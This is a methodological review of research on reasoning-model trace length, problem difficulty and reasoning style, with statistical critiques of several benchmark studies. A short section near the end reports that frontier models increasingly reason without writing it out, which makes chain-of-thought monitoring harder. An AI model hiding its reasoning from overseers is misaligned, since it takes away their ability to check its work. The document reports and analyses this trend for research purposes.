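The most common way to study difficulty is to sort a benchmark's problems by difficulty label, run models on all of them, and compare accuracy and trace length across levels. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) did this in *ProBench* with programming problems, which they graded easy, medium or hard using the contest sites' ratings. The traces of two early reasoning models were about 60% longer on medium problems than on easy ones, and only another 15% longer on hard ones. Yang and colleagues took the small second increase as a sign that models reason too little on difficult problems. But the relation between trace length and correctness can be measured only at levels where models solve some problems and fail others. None of the nine models tested solved any hard problems, so the data don't show that longer traces would have helped.

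### Three OpenAI models on Omni-MATH

Ballon, Algaba and Ginis (2025) ran an early and much larger study of this kind, *The Relationship Between Reasoning and Performance in Large Language Models*. They tested OpenAI's o1-mini, and o3-mini at medium and high reasoning effort, on the 4,428 problems of Omni-MATH. They split the problems into four tiers at the quartiles of the difficulty scale, and a separate model, Omni-Judge, marked the answers. Ballon and Algaba also worked on the pairwise difficulty ratings described above.

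Accuracy mostly fell from tier to tier while token use rose. There were exceptions, such as geometry, where all three models wrote more on the third tier than on the fourth and also scored better there. Accuracy also fell as traces got longer within each tier, and Ballon and colleagues concluded that difficulty alone does not explain the link between length and errors. They measured the link with a logistic regression:

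log(P(right) / P(wrong)) = β₀ + β₁ × tokens + tier effect + subject effect.

The left-hand side is the log-odds of a correct answer. The coefficient β₁ is the change in log-odds for each extra token, among problems of the same tier and subject.

| | o1-mini | o3-mini medium | o3-mini high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in log-odds per 1,000 tokens, unadjusted | 0.185 | 0.125 | 0.058 |
| Fall in log-odds per 1,000 tokens, adjusted for tier and subject | 0.161 | 0.108 | 0.051 |
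| Fall in accuracy per 1,000 tokens, adjusted (percentage points) | 3.16 | 1.96 | 0.81 |

Ballon and colleagues' first main conclusion is that o3-mini medium is more accurate than o1-mini but does not reason for longer. Their evidence for this is good. The two models' token counts have similar distributions over the whole benchmark, where selection on correct answers cannot distort the comparison, and nearly identical distributions over the problems each model solved. Their second main conclusion is that accuracy falls less per token in stronger models because those models use their tokens more effectively. Whether the evidence supports this depends on what the adjustment removed and on what the slope of accuracy against token count measures.

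### How much difficulty the tiers remove

Adjusting for tier and subject shrank the three coefficients by only 12% to 14%. Difficulty could still account for more than about an eighth of the link between length and errors, or even all of it, because adjusting for a label that tracks difficulty only weakly would produce the same small reduction.

Suppose token use is related to correctness only through difficulty. Also suppose that half of the variation in token use comes from difficulty and half from chance, and that the difficulty label captures a quarter of the variation in difficulty. In a linear regression, the slope of correctness on token use is then proportional to difficulty's share of the variation in token use. Before adjustment, that share is 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.50. Adjusting for the label leaves three quarters of the variation in difficulty, so the share becomes 0.75 / (0.75 + 1)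 = 0.43. The slope falls by 14%, and the 86% that remains is entirely due to difficulty.

A quarter is realistic because it lies between the shares that MATH levels and Codeforces ratings capture, and nothing suggests that Omni-MATH's labels are far better. The slopes that Ballon and colleagues found could still be real, but the calculation shows that the small reduction isn't evidence that they are.

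Results were similar when Omni-MATH's finer difficulty levels replaced the four tiers, so the breadth of the tiers is unlikely to be the main weakness. However, the finer levels are on the same scale, which does not measure how hard each problem is for o1-mini or o3-mini in particular.

Token limits may also have contributed. Ballon and colleagues capped o1-mini and o3-mini medium at 25,000 tokens and o3-mini high at 100,000. A model that reaches its cap usually has no final answer for the judge to mark, so a cap can produce failures that necessarily use many tokens. The regression also counts a problem once for each subject it belongs to, giving about 5,500 rows from 4,428 problems. This overstates the precision of the estimates, although effects this large would probably remain after a correction.

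Ballon and colleagues do not settle why longer traces are less often correct. Models may reason more on problems they cannot solve, or longer traces may give them more chances to make errors. The researchers still recommend limiting trace length, especially for weaker models, whose long traces are seldom right. The correlation alone justifies a limit as a way to save money, because the limit would mostly cut off attempts that were going to fail. But it would raise accuracy only if reasoning for longer does cause errors.

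### Why a flatter slope does not mean better reasoning

A slope in accuracy per 1,000 tokens depends on how many tokens a model tends to write. If a model wrote *k* times as many tokens on every problem and got the same ones right, the regression would fit just as well with β₁ divided by *k*. Model A in the worked example loses 65 points of accuracy between problems that take 2,000 tokens and problems that take 10,000, or 8.1 points per 1,000 tokens. If it padded every trace to twice the length with the same answers right, it would lose 4.1 points per 1,000, which would look like an improvement in reasoning.

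On the problems each setting of o3-mini solved, token counts at high effort look roughly like those at medium effort multiplied by slightly more than two. Doubling the token counts would halve the medium slope from 1.96 to 0.98, about 85% of the way to the high slope of 0.81. Ballon and colleagues attribute the flatter slope at high effort mainly to this stretching. They estimate that errors reach 50% among traces longer than about 12,000 tokens at medium effort and about 30,000 at high effort, which also fits a stretched scale.

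Accuracy can explain the difference between o1-mini and o3-mini medium, but stretching cannot, because their token counts are so similar. Model B uses the same number of tokens as Model A but solves more hard problems. Its accuracy therefore falls only 15 points between easy and hard problems, and its slope is 1.9 points per 1,000 tokens, compared with 8.1 for Model A. Similarly, in the regressions, the drop in log-odds from the easiest tier to the hardest at a given length was smaller for o3-mini medium (0.70) than for o1-mini (1.08).

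A flatter slope can come from longer traces or from better results on hard problems. The slope combines these two effects, while token use and accuracy measure them directly.

### OckBench

In *OckBench*, Du, Kang and colleagues (2025) compared accuracy and token use for 37 models and effort settings on 200 problems in mathematics, programming and science, using pass rate as the difficulty label. For nine settings of OpenAI's reasoning models, token use generally rose as pass rate fell. Among problems that the models rarely solved, token use was often very high but varied widely. Du and colleagues call this high use overthinking because the extra tokens did not lead to an answer. A comparison across problems cannot show whether fewer tokens would have done as well.

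One well-known contrast is between two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3.5. The 9-billion-parameter model solved 21.5% of the problems with an average of 116,200 tokens, while the 397-billion-parameter model solved 67.5% with an average of 26,200. Both attempted the same problems, and the averages include failed attempts, so neither the choice of problems nor counting only correct answers can explain the gap.

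Failures tend to be long, and the smaller, 9-billion-parameter model failed far more often, but this cannot fully explain its higher token use. The larger model averaged 26,200 tokens and failed on 32.5% of problems, so its failures could average at most 26,200 / 0.325, or about 80,600 tokens, even if its successes took none. If the smaller model's successes and failures had the same average lengths as the larger model's, its 78.5% failure rate would give an overall average of at most about 63,000 tokens, little more than half of what it actually generated. It must therefore generate more tokens when it fails, when it succeeds, or both. Most of the excess is in mathematics, where it averaged 200,000 tokens and solved 9% of the problems.

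The size of such gaps depends on how Du and colleagues chose the problems. They started from existing benchmarks, kept problems that a reference group of models solved between 10% and 90% of the time, and then selected those on which the models' token counts varied most. They reason that a wide spread means a problem has both efficient and roundabout solutions, but it could also mean that some models got stuck. Either way, the gaps are wider than they would be on a random sample of problems. The largest, a factor of 26 between DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5.4 at almost equal accuracy, reflects this selection as well as differences between the two models.

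OckBench ranks models by a combined score,

accuracy − 10 × ln(*T* / 10,000 + 1),

where accuracy is in percentage points and *T* is the average number of tokens. Doubling the length of long traces costs up to 6.9 points. The score is fair between models that take the same test, but difficulty counts against a model twice, by lowering its accuracy and by lengthening its traces. A score from a harder set of problems would be lower on both counts, so scores from different versions of the benchmark are not comparable.

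The relationship between token use and accuracy reverses when the effort setting changes and the problems stay the same. From low to extra-high effort, GPT-5.5's average token use rose from 1,600 to 13,300, and its accuracy rose from 75% to 90%.

### Models whose length does not follow difficulty

Labeling difficulty by human effort avoids the risk of circularity that comes with using pass rates. The map-and-photograph study *m2sv* timed people on 200 items and sorted them into thirds by median response time. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 82% on the quickest third to 65% and then 50%. Qwen3-VL-235B scored 50%, 48% and 31%, the last being about what guessing would give. Each third has only about 67 items, so these figures are uncertain by roughly six points, but the declines from the quickest third to the slowest are too large to be chance.

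The small fine-tuned Qwen models write nearly the same amount for every item. On the full validation set of 10,000 items, the first stage of tuning raised accuracy from 34.3% to 39.8% and the second raised it to 43.9%, with much shorter traces than the original model's. The training data may partly explain the uniform length, because it included only structured traces from Gemini 2.5 Pro that ended in the right answer, a filter that favours easier items.

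A slope measured across problems would be useless for judging these models, however steeply their accuracy falls. A model's response to difficulty can also vary between sets of problems. Gemini 3 Pro wrote more on harder map items, but Du and colleagues found that on most of OckBench it wrote about 20,000 tokens regardless of difficulty.

### Length deciles on MATH-500

Some studies sort traces by length rather than problems by difficulty. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* did this on MATH-500 and found that accuracy fell steeply in the longest traces for both DeepSeek-R1 and a small model distilled from it. The distilled model, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, was right 91.1% of the time in the tenth of traces where it was most accurate and 24.4% in the longest tenth. The decline was milder for QwQ-32B, from 93.3% to 73.3%, and for Qwen3-30B-Thinking, from 100% to 84.4%. The paper describes the Qwen3 trend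 as essentially flat, with a gap of only a few points, which understates a difference of 15.6 points.

The tenths pool all five difficulty levels of MATH, so difficulty could account for much of each decline. Each tenth also has only 45 traces, because the researchers drew three traces for each of 150 problems.

The stated length limit of 8,192 tokens may explain part of the contrast between models. The longest tenth of DeepSeek-R1's traces averaged 4,525 words, which may be close to the limit in text full of mathematical symbols. Qwen3's longest tenth averaged 8,898 words, more than 8,192 tokens could normally hold, so the limit does not seem to have applied to both models in the same way. If many of DeepSeek-R1's longest traces were cut off before reaching an answer, their low accuracy is weak evidence about the quality of its long reasoning.

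### Length as a predictor of correctness

Even if trace length does not cause errors, it could help users decide which answers to trust, as Ballon and colleagues suggest. Researchers usually measure such a signal by its AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a shorter trace than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. A useless signal scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1.

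Difficulty alone can produce a high AUROC. In the worked example, difficulty is the only link between length and correctness, yet Model A's AUROC is 0.85. Model B's is only 0.67 because more of its right answers are long. Two models can therefore differ in AUROC without differing in how they reason.

Devic, Peale and colleagues (2026) report in *Trace Length Is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models* that length still predicts correctness after they adjust for problem difficulty. They conclude that training a model to reason fundamentally changes the relationship between length and correctness. Their AUROCs were between 0.62 and 0.79 for reasoning models and between 0.56 and 0.60 for base models, which have not had that training. The signal was weaker on subsets of harder questions. This would be expected if length predicts correctness partly by separating easy questions from hard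 ones, because difficulty varies less within those subsets. As with the Omni-MATH tiers, the relationship that remains after adjustment could reflect a real effect of length or differences in difficulty that the difficulty label did not capture.

In a September 2026 reply, *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi ran eight open-weight models on 1,171 problems from five benchmarks, with eight attempts at each problem. Two of the model pairs each compared a Qwen3 model with its reasoning mode on and off, which kept the parameters the same. On MATH-500, the AUROC of length ranged from 0.838 to 0.929 and averaged 0.872 with reasoning and 0.878 without. Google's Gemma-3-27B, which has had no reasoning training, had the highest value. Althoubi had predicted that reasoning would strengthen the signal.

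These results show that length can be a strong signal without reasoning training. The two Gemma models are a better test of this than the comparison within Qwen3, because switching off Qwen3's reasoning mode doesn't undo its reasoning training.

Althoubi attributes the two studies' different results to question format. Devic and colleagues used knowledge and multiple-choice tests, where answer length varies little, whereas in open-ended mathematics it varies widely and tracks difficulty. On Althoubi's benchmarks, length scored between 0.757 and 0.965 on open-ended mathematics and between 0.521 and 0.798 on multiple choice. This explanation implies that difficulty accounts for much of the signal from length, although Althoubi did not adjust for difficulty.

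Guessing also lowers the AUROC of confidence signals on multiple-choice tests, because no property of a trace can distinguish a lucky guess from an unlucky one. Althoubi estimates that 53% of Gemma-3-12B's right answers on one four-option science test were lucky guesses, which would limit any confidence signal to an AUROC of about 0.735. Weaker models guess more, so guessing could explain some of the gap Devic and colleagues found between base and reasoning models.

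Althoubi found that the AUROC of length was lower on the other four benchmarks than on MATH-500 in all eight models, by between 0.079 and 0.220. *U-Space* (2026) found that the median wrong trace was between 1.33 and 4.79 times as long as the median right one on four benchmarks, but that the two distributions overlapped substantially. Comparing lengths may therefore help a user tell that one batch of answers contains more errors than another, but may be of little help in judging a single answer.

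On some tasks, accuracy rises with trace length. *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025) sorted each model's traces into quarters by length. Most models did slightly better in the longer quarters, with Claude Opus 4.5's score rising from 0.50 in the shortest to 0.58 in the longest. The correlations were weak, below 0.2, and statistically significant for only two models, but treating long traces as less reliable would still have been a mistake on this task.

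### Reasoning that leaves no tokens

All of these comparisons use the length of a trace to measure how much work the model did, an assumption that is getting weaker. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests new models, found that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). According to a Chinese news report on the study, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong contest student an estimated 40 minutes without writing out any working, compared with a limit of about 6 minutes for earlier models. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) found that this ability improves as base models get better at predicting text, so it is likely to keep growing.

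If a model can do some of its reasoning without writing it down, a short trace may mean that the problem was easy, that the model reasoned concisely, or that much of the reasoning never appeared as text. The share of unwritten reasoning may also change with difficulty, since a model can more easily skip the writing on problems it can solve without it. This makes comparisons between model generations especially hard to interpret. On OckBench, Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 7,500 tokens with 83.0% accuracy, while Opus 4.6 averaged 28,600 tokens with 84.5% accuracy. The newer model costs less to run per problem if the price per token is the same, but we cannot tell from its token count whether it reasons more efficiently or writes down less of its reasoning.

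## Reasoning style compared across difficulty levels

Token counts measure how much a model writes but not how it reasons. Studies of reasoning style examine whether models reason differently on harder problems or reason the same way for longer. The answer depends on how researchers count a reasoning behaviour and what they divide the count by.

### How researchers count behaviours

The simplest way to measure reasoning style is to count phrases from a list. Aneesh, Ibarraran and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning*, counted backtracking phrases such as "wait" and "let me reconsider" in the traces of models that predict the products of chemical reactions. They fixed the list before running their experiments, so they could not adjust it to suit the results. But a model can write "wait" and continue with the same approach, or drop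 an approach without using any listed phrase. Aneesh and colleagues call their count a surface measure. When they prompted a model to consider alternatives, it used backtracking phrases 2.4 times as often, but its accuracy did not improve.

A language model used as a judge can detect a change of approach even when no telltale word marks it. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* used Gemini 2.5 Flash to sort the paragraphs of DeepSeek-R1's traces into 17 kinds of mental process. The judge's agreement with experts, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.81 over all labels but 0.59 when every category counted equally, because agreement was worse on rare categories. Both figures may be too high, since the human annotators, who were the researchers themselves, corrected labels the model had already filled in, and people tend to leave plausible labels unchanged.

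A third method turns the trace into a graph in which each node is a claim and each arrow runs from a premise to a conclusion. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) did this for logic puzzles, where a program can check many of the claims against the solution. Language models supplied the arrows. The researchers inspected 200 inferences by hand and found that 75.5% were fully correct and most of the others lacked a premise.

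### Counts, densities and shares of traces

Suppose a model backtracks four times in a 2,000-token trace on an easy problem and fifteen times in a 10,000-token trace on a hard one. The count is nearly four times as high on the hard problem, but the behaviour density is lower, at 1.5 backtracks per 1,000 tokens compared with 2 on the easy problem. Whether the model backtracks more or less on hard problems therefore depends on whether researchers measure count or density.

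Some studies instead report the share of traces that contain a behaviour at least once. If a marker word turns up at random once per 2,000 tokens on average, the chance that a trace of *N* tokens contains it is

1 − e^(−*N*/2,000).

That comes to 63% for a 2,000-token trace and 99% for a 10,000-token one. A finding that nearly all traces on hard problems "contain reflection" may therefore mean only that those traces are long.

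Real data can follow this formula closely. After its first stage of training, the chemistry model that Aneesh and colleagues studied used 0.27 backtracking phrases per 1,000 tokens, and its traces averaged 488 tokens. The formula predicts that 12% of these traces would contain at least one such phrase, and 13% did. At the same rate, 93% of 10,000-token traces would contain at least one.

Density doesn't fully remove the effect of length either. Suppose a trace needs 1,000 tokens to set up the problem and each backtrack starts a new attempt of 500 tokens. A trace with two backtracks then has 2,000 tokens and a density of 1.0 backtracks per 1,000 tokens, while a trace with eighteen has 10,000 tokens and a density of 1.8. The density rises only because the setup is a smaller share of the longer trace. Other measures that are shares of the trace, such as the fraction of steps that lead nowhere,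 can shift for the same reason.

Averages of any of these measures also depend on which problems a benchmark contains. In *CODA*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained models to write less on problems they usually solve and more on problems they seldom solve. Compared with standard reinforcement learning, the method shortened the traces of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model by 77% on GSM8K but by only 8% on the 2024 AIME, a much harder mathematics competition. Accuracy fell by 0.4 points on each. Wu and colleagues also report that the method reduced redundant restatement on easy questions but left patterns of reflection on hard ones mostly unchanged. An evaluator could therefore find a large change in style or almost none, depending on the benchmark.

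Reasoning style can also change when the problems stay the same. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) used rule-based cues to track a model's behaviour on fixed programming and science benchmarks during training. Early versions of the model wrote very long responses that kept exploring unproductive paths, while later versions were more accurate and wrote less. Benchmark difficulty can't explain that change. As accuracy recovered, correct responses also came to contain more self-verification. Difficulty could help explain this second change, because a better model's correct responses include answers to harder problems.

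### Mental processes on MATH problems

In *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, hypothesis generation (making tentative guesses) and information organisation (restating or rearranging earlier results) became denser as MATH level and trace length increased. Analogy recall (comparing the problem to a familiar one) became less dense. The paper gives the direction of these correlations but not their size. Because harder problems also have longer traces, it is unclear whether density would still vary with difficulty if length were fixed, or with length if difficulty were fixed.

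These trends help in judging the paper's main comparison, between correct and incorrect traces. Incorrect traces come disproportionately from hard problems, so difficulty alone should give them more of any feature that increases with difficulty.

| Process | As MATH level rises | More common in | Could difficulty alone explain this? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis generation | Rises | Incorrect traces | Yes |
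| Information organisation | Rises | Correct traces | No, it predicts the opposite |
| Analogy recall | Falls | Incorrect traces | No, it predicts the opposite |

The link between information organisation and success is therefore more credible than one based on a simple comparison of right and wrong answers usually is. It also appeared in Codeforces traces and in a newer model, MiniMax-M2. Hypotheses were more common in incorrect traces, but this may be only because those traces come from harder problems.

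This argument assumes that the trends found within MATH continue into AIME, because the main comparison pools the two. AIME supplies 77% of the incorrect traces that the model labelled but only 46% of the correct ones. The size of the link is also uncertain. The paper says in one place that information organisation takes up over 4 percentage points more of correct traces than of incorrect ones, but gives a difference of 1.1 points where it compares machine labels with human ones. The human labels cover only 30 traces and give a range of −6.7 to +9.4 points for this difference. The paper counts the machine estimate as supported because it falls within that range, but the range also includes zero.

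### Strategy switching on unsolved mathematics

Wang and colleagues counted strategy switches on HorizonMath, whose difficulty levels run from 0 (problems people have already solved) to 3 (potential breakthroughs). They used a keyword list from Feng and colleagues and could count switches for only three open-weight models, because the other models' developers hide the reasoning traces.

| | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
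|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, switches per 1,000 tokens | 1.16 | 1.28 | 1.39 | 1.81 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, mean tokens | 62,800 | 63,500 | 61,800 | 54,800 |
| GLM 5.1, switches per 1,000 tokens | 1.04 | 1.37 | 1.69 | 3.00 |
| GLM 5.1, mean tokens | 56,100 | 67,900 | 59,500 | 59,400 |
| Kimi K2.6, switches per 1,000 tokens | 1.45 | 1.55 | 1.86 | 3.41 |
| Kimi K2.6, mean tokens | 59,200 | 53,700 | 60,600 | 64,100 |

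The direction of the finding is the same whether switches are measured by density or per trace. Multiplying density by mean length gives a rough count of switches per trace, which rises from about 73 to 99 for DeepSeek, from 58 to 178 for GLM and from 86 to 219 for Kimi. The increase can't come from a fixed setup taking up less of a longer trace, because trace length changes little between levels. Repetitive loops don't explain it either, since an automatic test found them in at most 1% of traces.

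None of the three models solved any problem above level 0, so every trace at levels 1 to 3 is a failure, and failure can't explain why switching became denser with each of those levels. This makes the comparison less confounded than most, although the levels rest on the researchers' judgement and the problems differ in kind as well as in difficulty. In one DeepSeek trace that Wang and colleagues print, the model tries one numerical formula after another to match a target value. If harder levels contain more problems that invite such guessing, a keyword list could record more switches without any deeper change in how the model reasons.

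Wang and colleagues suggest that models abandon each path sooner, which fits the results for DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi. They also claim that models use less effort overall. Of these three, that fits only DeepSeek, since GLM and Kimi wrote slightly more at level 3 than at level 0. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro also wrote less at level 3, but their reasoning traces are hidden, so it is unknown whether they switched paths more often.

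The evidence for a difference in style between correct and incorrect traces is weaker. Wang and colleagues report that Kimi spent 80% of its reasoning on activities such as planning and checking when it was right and 41% when it was wrong. But the 80% describes a single trace, because Kimi solved only one problem on the benchmark, at the easiest level.

### Reasoning graphs for logic puzzles

Berdoz and colleagues tested four models on 21 kinds of grid puzzle at four levels of difficulty. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.8% on the easiest level to 5.7% on the hardest, while its average token use rose from about 4,200 to 19,900. The other three models, all open-weight, fell to 1% or below on the hardest level.

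Berdoz and colleagues drew their graphs from just 85 solved attempts at a single puzzle, Tents, on grids from 4×4 to 7×7. All the attempts were by open-weight models because GPT-5's reasoning is hidden, so the graphs can't show how GPT-5's reasoning changed as its accuracy collapsed.

Larger graphs went with more mistakes. The number of claims in a graph had a correlation of −0.67 with the share of claims that were correct, and token use had one of −0.58. Berdoz and colleagues attribute both to difficulty, since harder puzzles need more claims and more text. They wanted a measure of structure that does not depend on size, and defined the efficiency of a graph as

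η = (ln *V* − *H*) / (ln *V* − ln *C*),

where *V* is the number of claims in the graph and *C* is the number needed to state the solution. *H* is an entropy that measures how widely the reasoning spreads. To calculate it, they let a quantity flow from the starting claims along the arrows, splitting equally at each fork, and recorded how much passed through each claim. If the flow is spread evenly over all the claims, *H* equals ln *V* and η is 0. If it is spread evenly over only as many claims as the solution needs, η is 1. A graph of 160 claims with a 10-claim solution, and flow spread evenly over 40 claims, has an efficiency of ln 4 / ln 16 = 0.5.

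Efficiency rose with the share of correct claims (a correlation of 0.37) but barely correlated with token use (−0.05), and Berdoz and colleagues conclude that token count is a poor guide to the quality of reasoning. However, the −0.05 figure pools three models that behave differently. The correlation between tokens and efficiency was about −0.40 within both DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3, but +0.18 within Kimi K2. With 20 to 35 traces per model, only the Qwen3 figure is statistically significant. Efficiency still fell as graphs grew (−0.42), so dividing by size did not remove the effect of difficulty.

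The value of η also depends on which language model extracts the claims. Across six extractors, the average efficiency of Qwen3's traces ranged from 0.15 to 0.29. DeepSeek's traces scored lowest with every extractor, so η is more reliable for ranking models than for measuring any one model's efficiency.

At each grid size, longer traces still had a lower share of correct claims, with correlations from −0.32 to −0.77. Differences in difficulty between grids of the same size could cause this, or longer reasoning could contain more errors even on the same puzzle. The researchers collected up to three traces of each puzzle, and comparing those would help separate the two explanations.

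### The path of a model's hidden states

*Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* looks at the model's internal computation instead of its words. As a model writes, each new token produces a hidden state, a long list of numbers that can be treated as a point in space. The successive points trace a path, and the path's directness is

directness = distance from first point to last / total length of the path.

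A straight path has a directness of 1, and a path that wanders back to its start has a directness of 0.

The measure depends on trace length by construction. If every step went in a random direction, the distance from the start would grow with the square root of the number of steps, while the path length would grow in proportion to the number of steps. A 10,000-token trace would then be 45% as direct as a 2,000-token trace made by the same process. Hard problems produce long traces, so a model's reasoning would appear to wander more on them even if the process were the same.

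The researchers compared six reasoning models with ordinary models from the same families, for example DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Each model made five attempts at each of 500 Codeforces problems, 500 MATH problems and 500 satisfiability puzzles. The researchers recorded hidden states at five layers, once every ten tokens, and measured difficulty with the Rasch model. They averaged each model's attempts at a problem. To correct for length, they fitted a line predicting directness from the logarithm of token use, then correlated the residuals (the differences between actual and predicted directness) with difficulty.

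Correcting for path length turned the reasoning models' correlation between difficulty and directness on Codeforces from negative to positive. Paths on harder problems were less direct overall, but more direct than their length would predict.

| Median across models | Codeforces | MATH | Satisfiability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected correlation, reasoning models | +0.41 | +0.05 | +0.26 |
| Corrected correlation, ordinary models | −0.04 | −0.11 | +0.24 |

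The Codeforces result was positive in all six reasoning models and at every layer, and it was already present in the first tenth of the trace. It held among correct attempts (+0.40) and, more weakly, among incorrect ones (+0.10), so the difference between right and wrong answers does not fully explain it. Removing the information that a linear probe could use to read difficulty from the hidden states did not change the result in the one reasoning model tested.

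The researchers conclude that reasoning training can change how a model's internal path responds to difficulty. But Codeforces is also where the paired models differ most in ability. By the paper's Rasch estimates, every reasoning model is at least 2.29 units above its partner there, so its odds of solving a given problem are at least about ten times as high. On MATH, four of the six reasoning models are slightly below their partners. Most Codeforces problems are therefore far too hard for the ordinary models, and that alone could make them respond little to further increases in difficulty. Comparing the models on problems that each solves equally often would better test what the training did.

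The paper also examined whether this pattern shows up in the text of the traces. Three small language models labelled every sentence of the Codeforces traces without seeing the problem's difficulty or whether the answer was right. Their labels agreed well (a kappa of 0.72), but nobody compared them with human labels, so the models may share the same mistakes. In the four models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the pattern was strongly associated with changes of strategy and expressions of doubt. In Microsoft's Phi-4-Reasoning, it was associated with checking instead, so no single reasoning style accounts for the pattern.

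### What removing length also removes

Trace length is partly a result of reasoning style. A model that abandons an approach has to write out another, so each change of strategy lengthens the trace. Correcting for length therefore removes some of the effect of changing strategy, along with the mechanical link it was meant to remove.

The correction also removes part of the effect of difficulty. Suppose directness equals *aL* + *bZ* plus noise, where *L* is length, *Z* is difficulty, both have a variance of 1, and the correlation between them is *r*. A line fitted on length alone has a slope of *a* + *br*, which includes the part of difficulty's effect that is correlated with length. Subtracting that line leaves *b*(*Z* − *rL*) plus noise, whose covariance with difficulty is *b*(1 − *r*²). If *r* is 0.8, this is only 36% of *b*. The weak results on MATH could therefore partly reflect overcorrection.

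In this linear case the correction shrinks the effect of difficulty but can't reverse its sign, so overcorrection does not explain the positive correlation on Codeforces. If the relationship between length and directness is curved, a straight-line correction would leave some of the effect of length and could produce a false result. The researchers therefore tried three other corrections. One based on the inverse square root of length agreed closely with the original across models (a correlation of 0.96). Another, using the logarithms of length and directness, did not agree with the original at all (−0.003), and a third, comparing traces within bands of similar length, tended to rank the models in the opposite order (−0.62). Reasoning models stayed above ordinary ones on Codeforces under all four corrections, so the direction of that gap is better supported than its size.

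A second measure is how unevenly the path bends. Its median correlation with difficulty on Codeforces ranged from −0.50 to −0.02, depending on the correction. The paper describes this measure as the more stable of the two, but one correction removes nearly all of the correlation.

Repeated attempts at the same problem can be used to correct for length without removing difficulty. These attempts differ in length while *Z* stays fixed, so a line fitted within problems has a slope of *a* instead of *a* + *br*. Subtracting *aL* from directness would then leave all of *bZ*. The researchers averaged the five attempts at each problem before fitting their line, which discarded the variation within problems. Some such variation exists, since about a fifth of the variation in directness was between attempts at the same problem in the model with 30 attempts per problem.

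## Repeated attempts at the same problem

Comparing one model's attempts at the same problem is the strongest way to control for difficulty without interfering with the reasoning, and it requires no difficulty label.

### Subtracting each problem's average

To combine results from many problems, researchers subtract each problem's average result from the result of every attempt at it. For example, if a model makes four attempts at one problem, they subtract the average of the four results from each one.

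| Tokens | Tokens minus mean | Correct (1) or not (0) | Correctness minus mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | −3,000 | 1 | +0.5 |
| 8,000 | −1,000 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 9,000 | 0 | 1 | +0.5 |
| 13,000 | +4,000 | 0 | −0.5 |

Multiplying the two differences in each row and adding the products gives −1,500 + 500 + 0 − 2,000 = −3,000. The squared differences add up to 26,000,000 for tokens and 1 for correctness, so the correlation is

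−3,000 / √(26,000,000 × 1) = −0.59.

Subtracting the average has the same effect as giving each problem its own baseline in a regression, known as a problem fixed effect. It removes every stable property of the problem, including its topic, its wording and any error in its answer key. For Model A in the worked example, all attempts at a problem have the same length, so every length difference would be zero and the correlation of −0.67 would disappear.

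Problems with long traces carry more weight in this calculation. Suppose the model also makes four attempts at an easier problem, using 1,000, 2,000, 2,000 and 3,000 tokens, and only the longest is wrong. The correlation for the easier problem alone is −0.82, but pooling the two problems gives −0.57, almost the same as for the harder problem alone, because the harder problem contributes 26 million of the 28 million total squared deviations in length. Dividing each problem's differences by their typical size would even out the weights.

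### Ten models on mathematics and science

Feng and colleagues applied this method to ten reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-OSS 120B. They took 50 questions from each of HARP's six difficulty levels, plus all 198 questions in GPQA-Diamond, a graduate-level science test. Each model produced 16 traces per question.

They measured the length of each trace and its review ratio, the share of its text that checks, restates or undoes earlier work. They also had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with its reasoning mode off, draw each trace as a graph of steps and mark the failed attempts. The failed-step fraction is the share of steps that failed, so a trace with 20 steps, 6 of them in abandoned branches, scores 0.3. A step counts as failed if it was abandoned, whether or not it was mistaken, so a trace can score 0 and still end in a wrong answer.

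Across repeated attempts at the same question, shorter traces and traces with less review were more often correct for most models. Claude 3.7 was an exception in mathematics, where its correct traces contained more review. A lower failed-step fraction was associated with correct answers in all ten models and on both tests.

The correlations were clearest on the three hardest levels of HARP. Results on easier questions were mixed, and some DeepSeek models did better with longer traces or more review. Feng and colleagues suggest that how a model reasons matters less on easy questions because it can solve them in many ways. Easy questions also provide less data, because when a model always gets a question right, there are no wrong answers to compare with the right ones. The researchers left out the easiest level because it had fewer than 100 usable traces, which means at most six questions with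 mixed results.

They also fitted a logistic regression with a baseline for each question, and its results matched the correlations. The regression uses the same traces, so it mainly shows that the findings depend little on the statistical method, although they call it a second line of evidence.

The failed-step fraction was the best of 15 graph measures tested, and the best of many measures tends to look better than it is. This is less of a concern here because the measure also did well on new problems from the 2025 AIME. In mathematics, correct traces tended to be shorter but to have a longer minimum chain of steps from question to answer. They therefore don't seem to contain less reasoning that builds on earlier steps.

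Temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses tokens, may still confound comparisons within a question. Feng and colleagues sampled nine of the models at four temperatures. If a higher temperature makes traces both longer and less accurate, it would produce a negative correlation between length and accuracy on the same problem. Claude 3.7 allowed only one temperature, and it is also the model that departed from the general pattern on review. This may be a coincidence, and comparing attempts at a single temperature would show whether it is.

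### Review, self-correction and abandoned branches

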